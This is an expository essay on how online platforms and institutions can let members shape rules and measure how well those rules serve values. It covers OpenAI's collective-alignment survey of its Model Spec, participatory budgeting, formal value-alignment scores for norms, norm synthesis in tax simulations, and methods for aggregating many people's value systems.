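### Forums and tools for self-rule

A company can avoid the turnout problem by inviting a representative sample instead of everyone. Meta, Facebook's parent company, did this in late 2022 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. More than 6,000 people from 32 countries joined an online forum about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. They read briefing material, discussed proposals in small groups, put questions to experts, and answered a survey before and after. Meta held another forum on generative AI in 2023.

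People who have heard the arguments probably give better evidence of what members would accept on reflection than people who click a link in an email. But Meta chose the topics and did not commit to following the participants' advice. Formally, the forums gave people less power than Facebook had promised in 2009, though that promise never bound the company in practice.

Other tools let members make decisions themselves. Amy Zhang, Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein presented one, PolicyKit, in 2020. On most platforms, only administrators and moderators hold special permissions. PolicyKit lets a community write a different procedure for making decisions as a short program and run it on a service it already uses, such as Slack or Reddit. For example, the community could require a random jury to approve the removal of a post. The software would choose the jurors, collect their votes and carry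 out the decision.

Zhang and colleagues used PolicyKit to build several procedures, including a jury and a way of promoting members modelled on Wikipedia's. This shows that communities can automate quite elaborate forms of self-government, but not that members will be willing to serve on juries. PolicyKit also depends on the host platform giving access to outside software, so the platform's owner can still stop communities from using it.

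### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on that behaviour. Each participant read 5 to 20 requests a user might make, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time.

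This result measures agreement with one model's interpretation of an ambiguous document, so it doesn't show that the public endorses 80% of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected its interpretation. OpenAI also chose the requests, and only people who could read English took part.

Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method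 missed, such as what participants wanted when a user hinted at suicide, but one researcher couldn't read responses from millions of people.

OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to adopt. One they adopted clarified the rule on persuasive political writing. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows such writing for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. It also allows criticism of pseudoscientific practices and calls for supportive responses to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Both of these provisions cover subjects raised in the survey, which may have contributed to them.

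The staff did not adopt two proposals with considerable public support. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the survey, many participants wanted the models to write political messages tailored to particular people or groups. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but postponed it, saying that doing it responsibly would take more research and product work.

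OpenAI later said it would allow erotica for verified adults, but in March 2026 it put the plan on hold indefinitely. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) cites the *Financial Times* on opposition from employees, some of whom doubted that the product fitted the company's mission, and from investors, who worried about its reputation. The plan still had no launch date in September, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

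A good argument for refusing tailored political messages is that they could manipulate their recipients, who are indirect stakeholders, whereas the survey asked people what they wanted a chatbot to write. Participants also judged each answer without considering what would happen if millions of people made the same request. An owner can therefore have reason to overrule its users for the sake of others, although OpenAI hadn't asked the potential recipients either. The case for the erotica decision is more mixed, because protecting children is also for the sake of others, but protecting the company's reputation serves the owner's own interests.

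The participants had no vote on any of this, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI also explained that proposals to change rules with higher authority in the Model Spec were less likely to succeed. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that users can't override. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

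The company has at least made it easier to see what the participants asked for. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released around 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers, some of which the participants wrote themselves. The full version includes criteria that conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another requires Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. Outsiders can use the full version to check whose wishes a decision went against, which makes the decision easier to criticise, but the company still makes it.

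### When most people stay away

Public bodies have trouble with turnout too. In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a government's budget. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) reports more than 10,000 such processes worldwide in 2021. Paris has one of the most successful, yet only 137,622 people took part in 2023, about 6.5% of its 2.1 million residents. That is well below the 30% turnout Facebook required for a vote to be binding.

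Some people may not vote because the result affects little. New York's participatory budget was $30 million in 2023, less than 0.03% of the city's $106 billion budget. Residents who skip that vote may still care how the city spends the rest.

Low turnout is not unfair in itself. If the 6.5% who voted resembled everyone else in Paris, a larger turnout would probably have produced much the same result. Abia and colleagues mention studies suggesting that participants tend to be wealthier than average, though they say the evidence is still limited. People who don't vote also have to live with the projects and help pay for them through their taxes.

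Marc Serramia and colleagues, whose work Abia and colleagues summarise, have proposed a correction for this bias. The city estimates a value system for the whole population, then chooses projects based on both the votes and how well each project fits those values. Serramia and colleagues found that this could produce a budget that largely satisfied both participants and non-participants, and was almost the best possible by the participants' own priorities.

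A correction like this can change a result. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the mutual-help platform can afford either a tool library or a minibus for hospital visits. Only 60 of its 240 members vote, with 60% choosing the tool library and 40% the minibus. The owner estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the tool library fits the whole membership's values at 0.3 and the minibus at 0.8. If votes and values have equal weight, the tool library scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 and the minibus scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the minibus wins.

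The result depends on the weights. If the votes have weight *w* and the values have weight 1 − *w*, the tool library wins whenever *w* is above about 0.71. An owner who knows the votes and the estimates before setting the weights can choose the winner. The owner should therefore publish the weights before the vote, and preferably let the members choose them.

### An estimate is not consent

Even with fixed weights, the correction has a more basic problem. Voting gives people some obligation to accept the result, but having their values estimated, perhaps without their knowledge, does not. Some people abstain in protest or because they trust their neighbours to decide, and the correction replaces that choice with an opinion they never gave.

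The estimate may also misjudge what members would choose, an error that a vote avoids. Someone who cares deeply about solidarity might still oppose the minibus because the patients would lose their conversations with the volunteer drivers. A value system doesn't include that reason unless somebody asks. An estimate based mostly on what active members write could also bring back the bias it is supposed to remove. Voters can check whether the owner recorded their choice correctly, but a silent member would find it much harder to challenge a number describing the values of 240 people.

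Supporters of the correction can reply that the people who stayed at home didn't consent to the voters' choice either. An uncorrected vote ignores their interests unless the voters share or consider them. This is a good reply when the alternative is to let 60 people decide for 240 without further inquiry. It justifies using the estimate as evidence, but it doesn't give whoever produced it the authority to overrule the voters.

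The owner could use the estimate as a warning instead. If the votes and the estimated values support the same project, the owner can go ahead with more confidence. If they conflict, as with the minibus, the owner can postpone the decision, telephone a random sample of the members who didn't vote, publish what they say, and hold a second vote. This takes longer, and some members may still not vote, but they will have had a real chance to correct the estimate.

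Some of the people affected by the rules can't vote on them, such as a child who waits at the school gate. An estimate of what the child needs may be better than nothing, but an advocate, as value sensitive design recommends, would be better. A teacher from the school, for example, could object if the owner misunderstood those needs.

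## How can one tell whether a rule promotes a value?

Whoever has the final say over a rule also has to predict what it will do. Suppose members vote to show every request for help to the whole community because they want to promote solidarity. They are assuming that more requests will then get an answer. If they are wrong, the rule won't promote solidarity, even if they sincerely value it.

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, propose a way to quantify such predictions. They assume that a rule serves a value through its consequences, so they assess it by comparing the situations it leads to.

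### States, transitions and preferences

The model describes the world as a set of states, a set of actions, and a set of transitions, each of which leads from one state to another through an action. A norm changes the transitions. For example, suppose someone with €1,000 receives a salary of €2,000. Without taxes, this action leads to a state in which the person has €3,000. Under a 20% income tax, it leads to one in which they have €2,600.

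A value is a graded preference between states. Prf(*s*, *s′*) is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much a given person prefers state *s′* to state *s* with respect to a given value. A positive number means *s′* is better, a negative number means it is worse, and zero means the two are equally good. Only facts relevant to the value should affect this number. For gender equality, whether men and women earn the same is relevant, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 is not.

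A path is a series of transitions, each starting where the previous one ended. The alignment of a norm *n* with a value *v*, for a person *α*, is the average change in preference along the paths that the norm makes possible:

Algn(*n*, *v*, *α*) = Σ Prf(*s*, *s′*) / *L*

Σ means adding up Prf for every transition on every path possible under *n*, using *α*'s preferences with respect to *v*. *L* is the total number of those transitions. A positive result means the norm tends to make things better according to *v*. To compare two norms, one subtracts one norm's alignment from the other's. Most realistic worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues suggest randomly sampling paths of a fixed length.

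### A request for help in numbers

Suppose the owner of the mutual-help platform has to decide who sees a request. The owner expects members to answer 80% of requests if everyone sees them, and 50% if only the requester's friends do. An answered request scores +0.6 on solidarity and an unanswered one scores −0.4. On privacy, showing a request to everyone scores −0.5 and showing it only to friends scores −0.1, whether or not anyone answers.

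| | Everyone sees the request | Only friends see it |
|---|---|---|
| Solidarity | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.10 |
| Privacy | −0.5 | −0.1 |

This calculation departs from the basic formula, which counts every path equally. Both rules allow the same two outcomes, an answer or no answer, so under equal counting each would score (0.6 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.10 on solidarity. The wide audience would then lose its main advantage. Sierra and colleagues do suggest that less probable paths could count for less.

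The wide rule is better for solidarity and worse for privacy, so the choice depends on the weight given to each value. The owner would have to estimate these weights from members' choices and reasons. If solidarity has weight *w* and privacy 1 − *w*, the wide rule scores 0.4*w* − 0.5(1 − *w*), or 0.9*w* − 0.5. The friends-only rule scores 0.1*w* − 0.1(1 − *w*), or 0.2*w* − 0.1. The wide rule scores higher if 0.7*w* is more than 0.4, so *w* must be more than 4/7, or about 0.57.

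If the neighbours give solidarity a weight of 0.7, the wide rule scores 0.13 and the friends-only rule 0.04. If the patients give it 0.4, the scores are −0.14 and −0.02. The wide rule therefore scores higher for the neighbours and the friends-only rule scores higher for the patients, even though the facts about what the rules do are the same in both cases.

Both of the patients' scores are negative, and a ban on requests could score even lower, because a patient who can't ask for a lift still needs one. If an unmet need scores −0.4 on solidarity, as an unanswered request does, the ban scores 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16 and comes last. A model that counts only requests would give the ban a score of zero and rank it first, because it omits everyone who needs help but doesn't ask.

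### Judging a rule from someone else's perspective

Alignment is always relative to a particular person because it depends on that person's preferences. Montes and colleagues would let each software agent have its own interpretation of a value, so two agents can disagree about a norm even if they give every value the same weight.

Suppose a neighbour and a patient both give solidarity and privacy equal weight. Using the privacy scores above, the patient gives the friends-only rule an overall score of 0 and the wide rule −0.05, so the friends-only rule ranks higher. The neighbour mostly borrows ladders, and scores the loss of privacy at only −0.1 for the wide rule and zero for the friends-only rule. The wide rule then ranks higher for the neighbour, with an overall score of 0.15 against 0.05.

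Osman describes work that gives software agents a "theory of mind", a model of what others think and want, so that they can also assess norms by other agents' value systems. This could help them negotiate, because an agent could propose a rule it expects the others to accept. To judge the wide rule as the patient would, the neighbour's agent has to use the patient's scores as well as the patient's weights. If it changed only the weights, it would still treat a request for a lift to hospital like a request for a ladder. Its model of the patient may also be wrong, and on a platform with 240 members one can usually ask the patient.

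### Searching for rules automatically

Comparing two rules by hand is easy, but many rules contain numbers that someone has to choose, such as the size of a fine or the monthly limit on requests. Computer scientists call the automatic search for suitable rules norm synthesis. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) applies it to a simulated society with taxes.

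The society has 200 agents, each starting with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of them always try to evade tax. In each round, four norms apply:

- Each fifth of the population, from poorest to richest, pays a set percentage of its wealth into a common fund.
- The fund grows by 5%, and each fifth gets back a set share of it.
- The authorities catch each evader with a set probability, which can't exceed 50%.
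- Evaders who are caught pay the tax and a fine.

These norms contain twelve adjustable numbers, and Montes and Sierra looked for the settings that best promoted equality and fairness. They defined equality as 1 − 2 × *G*, where *G* is the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything. They defined fairness as 2 × *P* − 1, where *P* is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. Both scores run from −1 to 1. Montes and Sierra scored only the final state after ten rounds, averaged over 500 simulated runs, whereas Sierra and colleagues average over every transition.

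The search used a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with 100 random settings, repeatedly picks two at random and keeps the better one, and blends the winners to produce new settings. The best five in each generation carry over unchanged. The search ends when a setting scores above 0.9 or after many generations without improvement.

| What the search maximised | Tax rates, poorest to richest fifth (%) | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest fifth (%) | Chance of catching an evader | Fine | Equality score | Fairness score |
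|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Equality × fairness | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two scores | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The best rules for equality left nearly everyone with similar wealth but let most of the evaders become the richest agents. The best rules for fairness taxed the richer groups heavily, because uncaught evaders tended to rise into them. They gave much of the money to the middle, where most agents were honest. These rules also made many honest agents poorer, but the formula for fairness measured only where the evaders ended up, so harm to anyone else didn't lower the score.

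Harsher punishment didn't always produce more fairness either. The settings in the last row caught more evaders and imposed higher fines than those in the row above, but scored lower on fairness. An owner relying on intuition might well have chosen the harsher settings to promote fairness.

*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) extends this kind of search to several values at once and to agents who differ from one another. It treats each value as a separate goal, so the values need not be compatible. This usually leaves several good compromises, and somebody still has to choose among them.

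### Which rule made the difference?

A set of rules can score well even if one of them contributes nothing. Montes and Sierra divide the credit among the rules using the Shapley value, which is unrelated to moral values. It is a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributes.

They start from a baseline in which no norm has any effect, then add the norms one at a time and record how much each changes the alignment. A norm's contribution can depend on which others are already in force, so they average over every possible order:

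φ(*n*) = average of [Algn(earlier norms and *n*) − Algn(earlier norms)]

Here φ(*n*) is the Shapley value of norm *n*, and the "earlier norms" are those that come before it in a given order. Four norms can be ordered in 24 ways. The four Shapley values add up to the total improvement over the baseline.

The rules raised the equality score from 0.34 to 0.95, an improvement of 0.61. Tax collection accounted for 0.50 of this, and the other three norms for very little. The rules raised the fairness score by 1.52. Redistribution, detection and fines each accounted for between 0.42 and 0.46 of this, and tax collection for 0.19.

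On the mutual-help platform, this could show that a rota had produced nearly all of the improvement and the limit on requests almost none, in which case the owner could drop the limit. But Montes and Sierra warn that a rule with a Shapley value of zero may still matter if adding rules sometimes lowers the alignment. This happened when they combined equality and fairness, and tax collection scored zero. A rule's benefits in some combinations can cancel out its harm in others.

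### Choosing from a list when members only rank their values

A community may be able to rank its values without being able to say how much more one matters than another. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) presents a method for choosing rules that uses only such a ranking. A decision maker lists the possible rules, notes which conflict or duplicate each other, and states which values each promotes.

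In one example, a country chooses rules for its airport borders and ranks free movement above safety. One norm promotes free movement by letting everybody cross freely. Six others promote safety. Three of them require an identity card, a passport or a security check, and the other three require a customs form from everyone, from foreigners or from locals. None of the six is compatible with free crossing.

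An earlier method by the same group turned the ranking into points, giving a rule 1 point for promoting safety and 2 for promoting free movement. Allowing free crossing earned 2 points, while requiring a passport, a security check and a customs form from everyone earned 1 each, or 3 in total. The method therefore chose the safety rules, although the country had ranked free movement first.

The new method compares sets of norms by how many norms in each promote the top-ranked value, and the next value counts only if there is a tie. When safety ranks second in this example, that amounts to giving free crossing 7 points and each safety norm 1, so free crossing wins even against all six safety norms together. If safety ranks first, the method selects a passport or an identity card, together with the security check and the customs form. The same choice results if the two values rank equally, because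 there are more norms for safety. That last result depends on how the list is drafted, since dividing one safety rule into three gives safety a numerical advantage.

A ranking also prevents any trade-off between values. If the neighbours weighted solidarity at 0.55 and privacy at 0.45, the earlier calculation would favour the friends-only rule, because 0.55 is below 4/7. A method that used only the ranking, with solidarity first, and the fact that the wide rule promoted solidarity would choose the wide rule even if it added very little solidarity and greatly reduced privacy.

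Montes and Sierra also object that people decide in advance which norms promote which values, and that nobody tests whether they are right. An owner who wants more requests answered needs to test whether a norm has that effect.

### The formula can decide the answer

Testing a rule by its results works only if everyone accepts the measure. Sierra and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters with a repeated game for two players. Each player gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player gains nothing and the other gains 9. The researchers compare three norms: no tax, a fixed tax of one third on all gains, and an incremental tax that takes 5 from a gain of 9, 3 from a gain of 6, and nothing from a gain of 3.

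They score these norms with four formulas that a player might use for "equality". One rewards any reduction in the relative gap between the players' totals. Two combine equality with the player's own gain in different ways, and the last rewards the player's own gain regardless of equality.

By the first formula, the incremental tax is best whenever one player always makes the same move and the other moves at random. The fixed tax does no better than no tax. Suppose both players cooperate once, and then only the first one does. Without tax, their totals are 6 and 15, so the first player is 60% behind. With the fixed tax, the totals are 4 and 10, which is also a 60% gap. With the incremental tax, they are 3 and 7, a 57% gap. Under the two mixed formulas, all three norms usually score the same. Under the last one, no tax scores highest when the player who always makes the same move cooperates.

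Few people would say that last formula measures equality, but the mathematics works as well with it. Even serious measures of inequality differ, and Osman mentions the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index, and says there are many more.

uHelp's two definitions of fairness would cause the same problem. A limit on requests from people who never volunteer would probably raise the score for balanced give and take, but a rota would do far more for an even division of the work. A report that the limit "increased fairness by 0.3" would tell members nothing until they knew which definition the owner had used.

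One remedy is to learn the formula from people's judgements. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn it from comparisons between options. Osman describes a project with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, in which doctors read patient cases and mark whether an action promotes, harms or doesn't affect each of four principles of medical ethics, such as autonomy. An algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit their answers. The programmer no longer chooses the formula, but the result will reflect how doctors understand autonomy, and patients may understand it differently.

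### People may not behave like the simulation

In the tax simulation, evaders always try to evade and everyone else always pays. Nobody hides money, works less or leaves after losing 72% of their wealth. Montes and Sierra kept the agents simple on purpose and don't offer the simulation as a guide to real tax policy. They expect the best rules to depend on how agents make decisions. The experiment is good evidence that a search can find rules that suit a given formula, but no evidence that a government should adopt those rules.

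The figures of 80% and 50% for the help requests are just as uncertain. When everyone sees a request, each member may leave it to somebody else. The owner can at least work out how large an error would change which rule is better. With the scores above, a rule's alignment with solidarity is its answer rate minus 0.4. For neighbours who give solidarity a weight of 0.7, the wide rule is better only if members answer more than about 67% of requests. If the real rate were 60%, the friends-only rule would be better even for these neighbours.

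Trying each rule for a month and counting the answers would be safer. The owner should also check whether some people have stopped asking, because a rule that discourages the patients who care most about privacy could raise the percentage of requests answered while fewer people get help.

Simulations are more useful for broad comparisons than for choosing exact settings. In one that Osman mentions, experts had sorted policies by whether they discriminate against poor people, and the discriminatory policies led to more inequality. That conclusion could hold even if the simulation had errors that would make a recommended tax rate of 37% meaningless.

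### Harms that an average hides

Suppose an employer sees one of the requests that went to everyone, learns that a patient is ill and fires the patient. The owner changes the privacy score for that request from −0.5 to −1, the lowest possible. If there were 100 requests, the average falls from −0.5 to −0.505. Even a more serious harm to that one person couldn't lower the average further, because the scale stops at −1. A slightly higher answer rate would be enough to offset the drop.

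*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies a similar formula to a self-driving car. Going from a safe state to an unsafe one counts as −0.2, and going from an unsafe state to an accident counts as −0.4, so an accident is treated as only twice as bad as a moment of danger. A rule to drive slowly at all times scores 0 on safety, because the car stays in a safe state, while a rule to drive fast when it is safe scores about −0.22. A designer who gave enough weight to efficiency could still justify the fast rule. Barez and Torr acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their approach empirically.

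People who believe in rights usually think that small benefits to many people can't justify some harms to one person. Judging rules by their worst outcome instead of their average would respect this, but it would rule out almost every rule, since any rule about help could end badly for someone. Montes and colleagues suggest giving each value a threshold that an agent tries to reach but need not exceed. The owner could similarly set a minimum level of privacy for every member, discard any rule likely to breach it, and use the averages only to choose among the rest. The formula doesn't determine how high that minimum should be, which is a moral decision.

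Designers can also easily leave out consent. One patient might choose to tell the whole community about an illness, while the platform sends another patient's request to everyone without asking. Both cases may end in the same state, with the same people knowing about the illness. The formula then gives them the same score unless the designers record who made the choice, which they will do only if they already think it matters.

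## Can many people's value systems be combined into one?

An alignment score depends on one person's value system, so a platform with 240 members can have 240 different scores for the same rule. It would be simpler to combine the members' value systems into one and score each rule once. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for doing this. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) extended the method and tried it on a second dataset.

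### Finding the closest value system

The method looks for the value system that is closest overall to everyone's. It has two steps, because members can disagree both about what a value means and about how much it matters. The first step deals with meaning. For each value and each action, it combines the members' judgements of how far the action promotes or harms the value into a single figure. The second step combines the members' priorities, which may be weights, rankings or comparisons between pairs of values.

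Both steps choose the combined figures that make this quantity as small as possible:

*U* = (Σ *w* × |*x* − *c*|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *x* is a member's figure, *c* is the combined figure, and *w* is the member's influence, which is 1 for everybody if all members count equally. Σ adds up the results for every member and every entry in the value system. The number *p* is 1 or more and sets how heavily large disagreements count. If *p* is 1, a gap of 0.4 counts twice as much as a gap of 0.2. If *p* is 2, it counts four times as much, and if *p* is 3, eight times. As *p* approaches infinity, the largest gap outweighs all the others, so the method makes that gap as small as possible.

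When everyone has equal influence, the combined figure is the median if *p* is 1, the average if *p* is 2, and the midpoint between the lowest and highest figures if *p* is infinite. For other settings of *p*, Lera-Leri and colleagues use an algorithm that approaches the answer in repeated steps.

Suppose five members of the mutual-help platform give privacy weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

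| *p* | Combined weight | Average gap | Largest gap | Combined weight if the last member reports 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Infinity | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Going from the first setting to the last halves the largest gap and doubles the average gap. It also produces a weight of 0.55, which is not close to any member's weight.

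That would matter less if the members were estimating a fact. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) describe a famous 1907 case in which around 800 people at an English agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, close to the true weight of 1,198, although the typical guess was much further off. Individual errors can cancel out when there is a true answer. But a patient who gives privacy a weight of 0.9 isn't misjudging a number that the neighbours know better. The combined weight is a compromise, so anyone defending it has to show that it is fair.

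### Are the settings utilitarian and egalitarian?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* an "ethical principle". They describe the result for *p* = 1 as utilitarian because it minimises total disagreement and so, in their view, maximises total welfare. They describe the result for *p* = ∞ as egalitarian because it minimises the disagreement of whoever is furthest from it, and they compare this to Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Both labels come from earlier work in social choice.

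The first label fits only if a member's loss of welfare is proportional to the gap. If a gap twice as large does four times the harm, a utilitarian should minimise the sum of the squared gaps, which means setting *p* to 2. A utilitarian would also consider what is at stake for each person, which the formula leaves out. A patient may lose a job through a loss of privacy that a neighbour would hardly notice. "Majoritarian" would be a better name. As Dietrich and List point out, with an odd number of people the median is the only figure that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. In the example, the three members who agree on 0.2 get exactly what they want, and the other two members' answers have no effect on the result.

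The second label is more misleading. Rawls's worst-off are the people with the poorest prospects in life, and their values may be ordinary. Under this setting, a rich member with eccentric views has far more influence on the result than a wheelchair user who gives every value an average weight. The setting is also an odd way of treating people equally, since only the highest and lowest weights reported for a value affect its combined weight. If another 200 people joined the five members and all gave privacy a weight of 0.2, the combined weight would still be 0.55.

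### Who gains by exaggerating

The last column of the table shows what happens if the fifth member claims to give privacy a weight of 1.0. The average rises from 0.36 to 0.38 and the midpoint from 0.55 to 0.60, so both move towards what this member wants. The median stays at 0.2 because the fifth member's true weight is already above it. Reporting a weight below 0.2 could only lower the median.

By the same reasoning, no member can gain by misreporting their figure when the group uses the median, provided that each prefers results closer to their own figure. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) calls such preferences "single-peaked" and notes that, when all voters have them, groups who coordinate their reports can't manipulate the median either. A large group gives the average some protection, because one person among 240 can hardly move it, but it gives the midpoint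 none, because a single extreme report moves it just as far as in a group of five.

Other members can exaggerate too. If all five know that the owner will average their reports, the three who want 0.2 will report 0, and the fifth will report 1. The fourth can then report 0.5, which brings the average to exactly 0.3, as that member wants. Nobody can now get a better result by changing only their own report, but all five reports are false and would misrepresent the members' values if the owner published them.

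Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, study the similar problem of voters who each propose a way to divide a budget. One of their rules, which applies when there are only two values to weigh, say privacy and solidarity, would reach 0.3 from honest reports. It adds six imaginary reports, spread evenly from 0 to 1, to the five real ones and takes the median of all eleven. Exaggerating still doesn't help, but a minority has more influence than it would with the ordinary median. If 200 neighbours gave all the weight to solidarity and 40 patients gave it all to privacy, the ordinary median would give privacy nothing, while this rule would give it one sixth, which is the patients' share of the group.

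With three or more values, the medians may not add up to 1. For example, suppose each of three members gives a different value a weight of 0.6 and the other two values 0.2 each. Every median is then 0.2, so the medians add up to only 0.6. Freeman and colleagues solve this by shifting the imaginary reports upwards until the medians add up to 1. They prove that nobody can gain by misreporting if members judge a result by the total gap between its weights and their own.

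Another option is to measure one distance between whole value systems instead of a gap for each entry. The value system with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone's is called the geometric median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) proves that a minority of colluding voters can't move it arbitrarily far, whereas a single voter can move an average that far. Voters can still sometimes gain from a false report, so the protection is weaker than for a median of single figures.

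### Dutch residents on energy policy

The 2024 paper added a case study based on the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the estimated value systems of 795 participants, giving each equal influence. Each value system consisted of a ranking of five values and a table of which values the person considered relevant to which policies.

The combined rankings are below. The figures are positions, so a lower figure means a higher priority.

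| *p* | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

As *p* rises, every value moves towards third place, and at infinity all five are tied. This happens because, among 795 people, somebody will rank a given value first and somebody else will rank it last, and the midpoint between first and fifth is third. Almost any large group would produce the same tie, however its other members ranked the values.

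Raising *p* from 1 to infinity to include the minority reduced the largest gap between a participant's ranking and the combined one from three positions to two, while the average gap rose by only 8%. But the average gap doesn't measure how much useful information is lost when the rankings are combined. If a council asked its residents what mattered most to them and the combined ranking showed that everything mattered equally, the council would have lost nearly everything useful in their answers.

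The combined interpretations had a similar problem at both extremes of *p*. With *p* = 2, each entry is the percentage of participants who linked a value to a policy. The most common link, at 45.2%, was between leadership and the policy of letting the municipality take charge. Since no link reached 50%, setting *p* to 1 produced a table of zeros, in which no value was relevant to any policy. Setting *p* to infinity produced a table in which every entry was 0.5, because at least one person had made each link and at least one had not. This halved the largest gap between a participant's entry and the combined one, from 1 to 0.5, but it left every participant 0.5 away on every entry and raised the average gap several times over.

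### Thirty-four European countries

The other case study, which first appeared in the 2022 paper, used the European Values Study, a large survey, and treated each of 34 countries as a single member. It compared two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity was the share of its people who said religion was important in their lives, which ranged from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. The researchers based the interpretations of the values on the views of religious and non-religious people on divorce and on parenthood by homosexual couples.

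| *p* | Preference for religiosity, countries equal | Preference for religiosity, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

A figure above 0.5 means that the combined value system puts religiosity first. When countries are weighted equally, it always does, though only barely when *p* is 1. When they are weighted by population, large, less religious countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain lead the combined system to put permissiveness first until *p* reaches 3, when religiosity moves ahead. When *p* is infinite, the weights have no effect. The result of 0.58 is the midpoint between Czechia and Georgia, so Georgia, with about 4 million people, has more influence on it than Germany, with over 80 million.

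With the population weights, raising *p* from 1 to infinity reduces Georgia's gap from about 0.50 to 0.36. Germany's preference for religiosity is 0.36, so its gap rises from about 0.08 to 0.22. Whether that is fair depends on what the combined value system is for. If a European body used it to set policy on adoption, many millions of people would have to accept rules further from their views so that a much smaller number could have rules slightly closer to theirs.

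The choice of *p* could reverse such a policy. With the same survey answers, weighted by population, the combined value system's overall score for parenthood by homosexual couples is 0.11 (support) when *p* is 1 and −0.12 (opposition) when *p* is infinite.

Lera-Leri and colleagues meant this as a simplified illustration, and it would be poor evidence about European values. The share of people who call religion important doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers it to permissiveness. Treating the average opinion of religious people as the meaning of "religiosity" misrepresents the many believers who disagree with that average. The countries' residents were also not asked whether they wanted their values combined.

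### Choosing *p*

Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend that whoever chooses *p* plot how far each combined result is from the results at the two extremes. The "transition point", where the two distances are equal, was close to 3 in the Dutch case and between 2 and 3 in the European one. It can also differ between the two steps. In the 2022 version of the European study, with population weights, a *p* of 2.5 was on the egalitarian side for interpretations and slightly on the utilitarian side for priorities. So a setting that favours outliers in one step may not do so in the other, and an owner can't just copy a number that worked elsewhere. The plots describe the options well but give no reason to prefer one.

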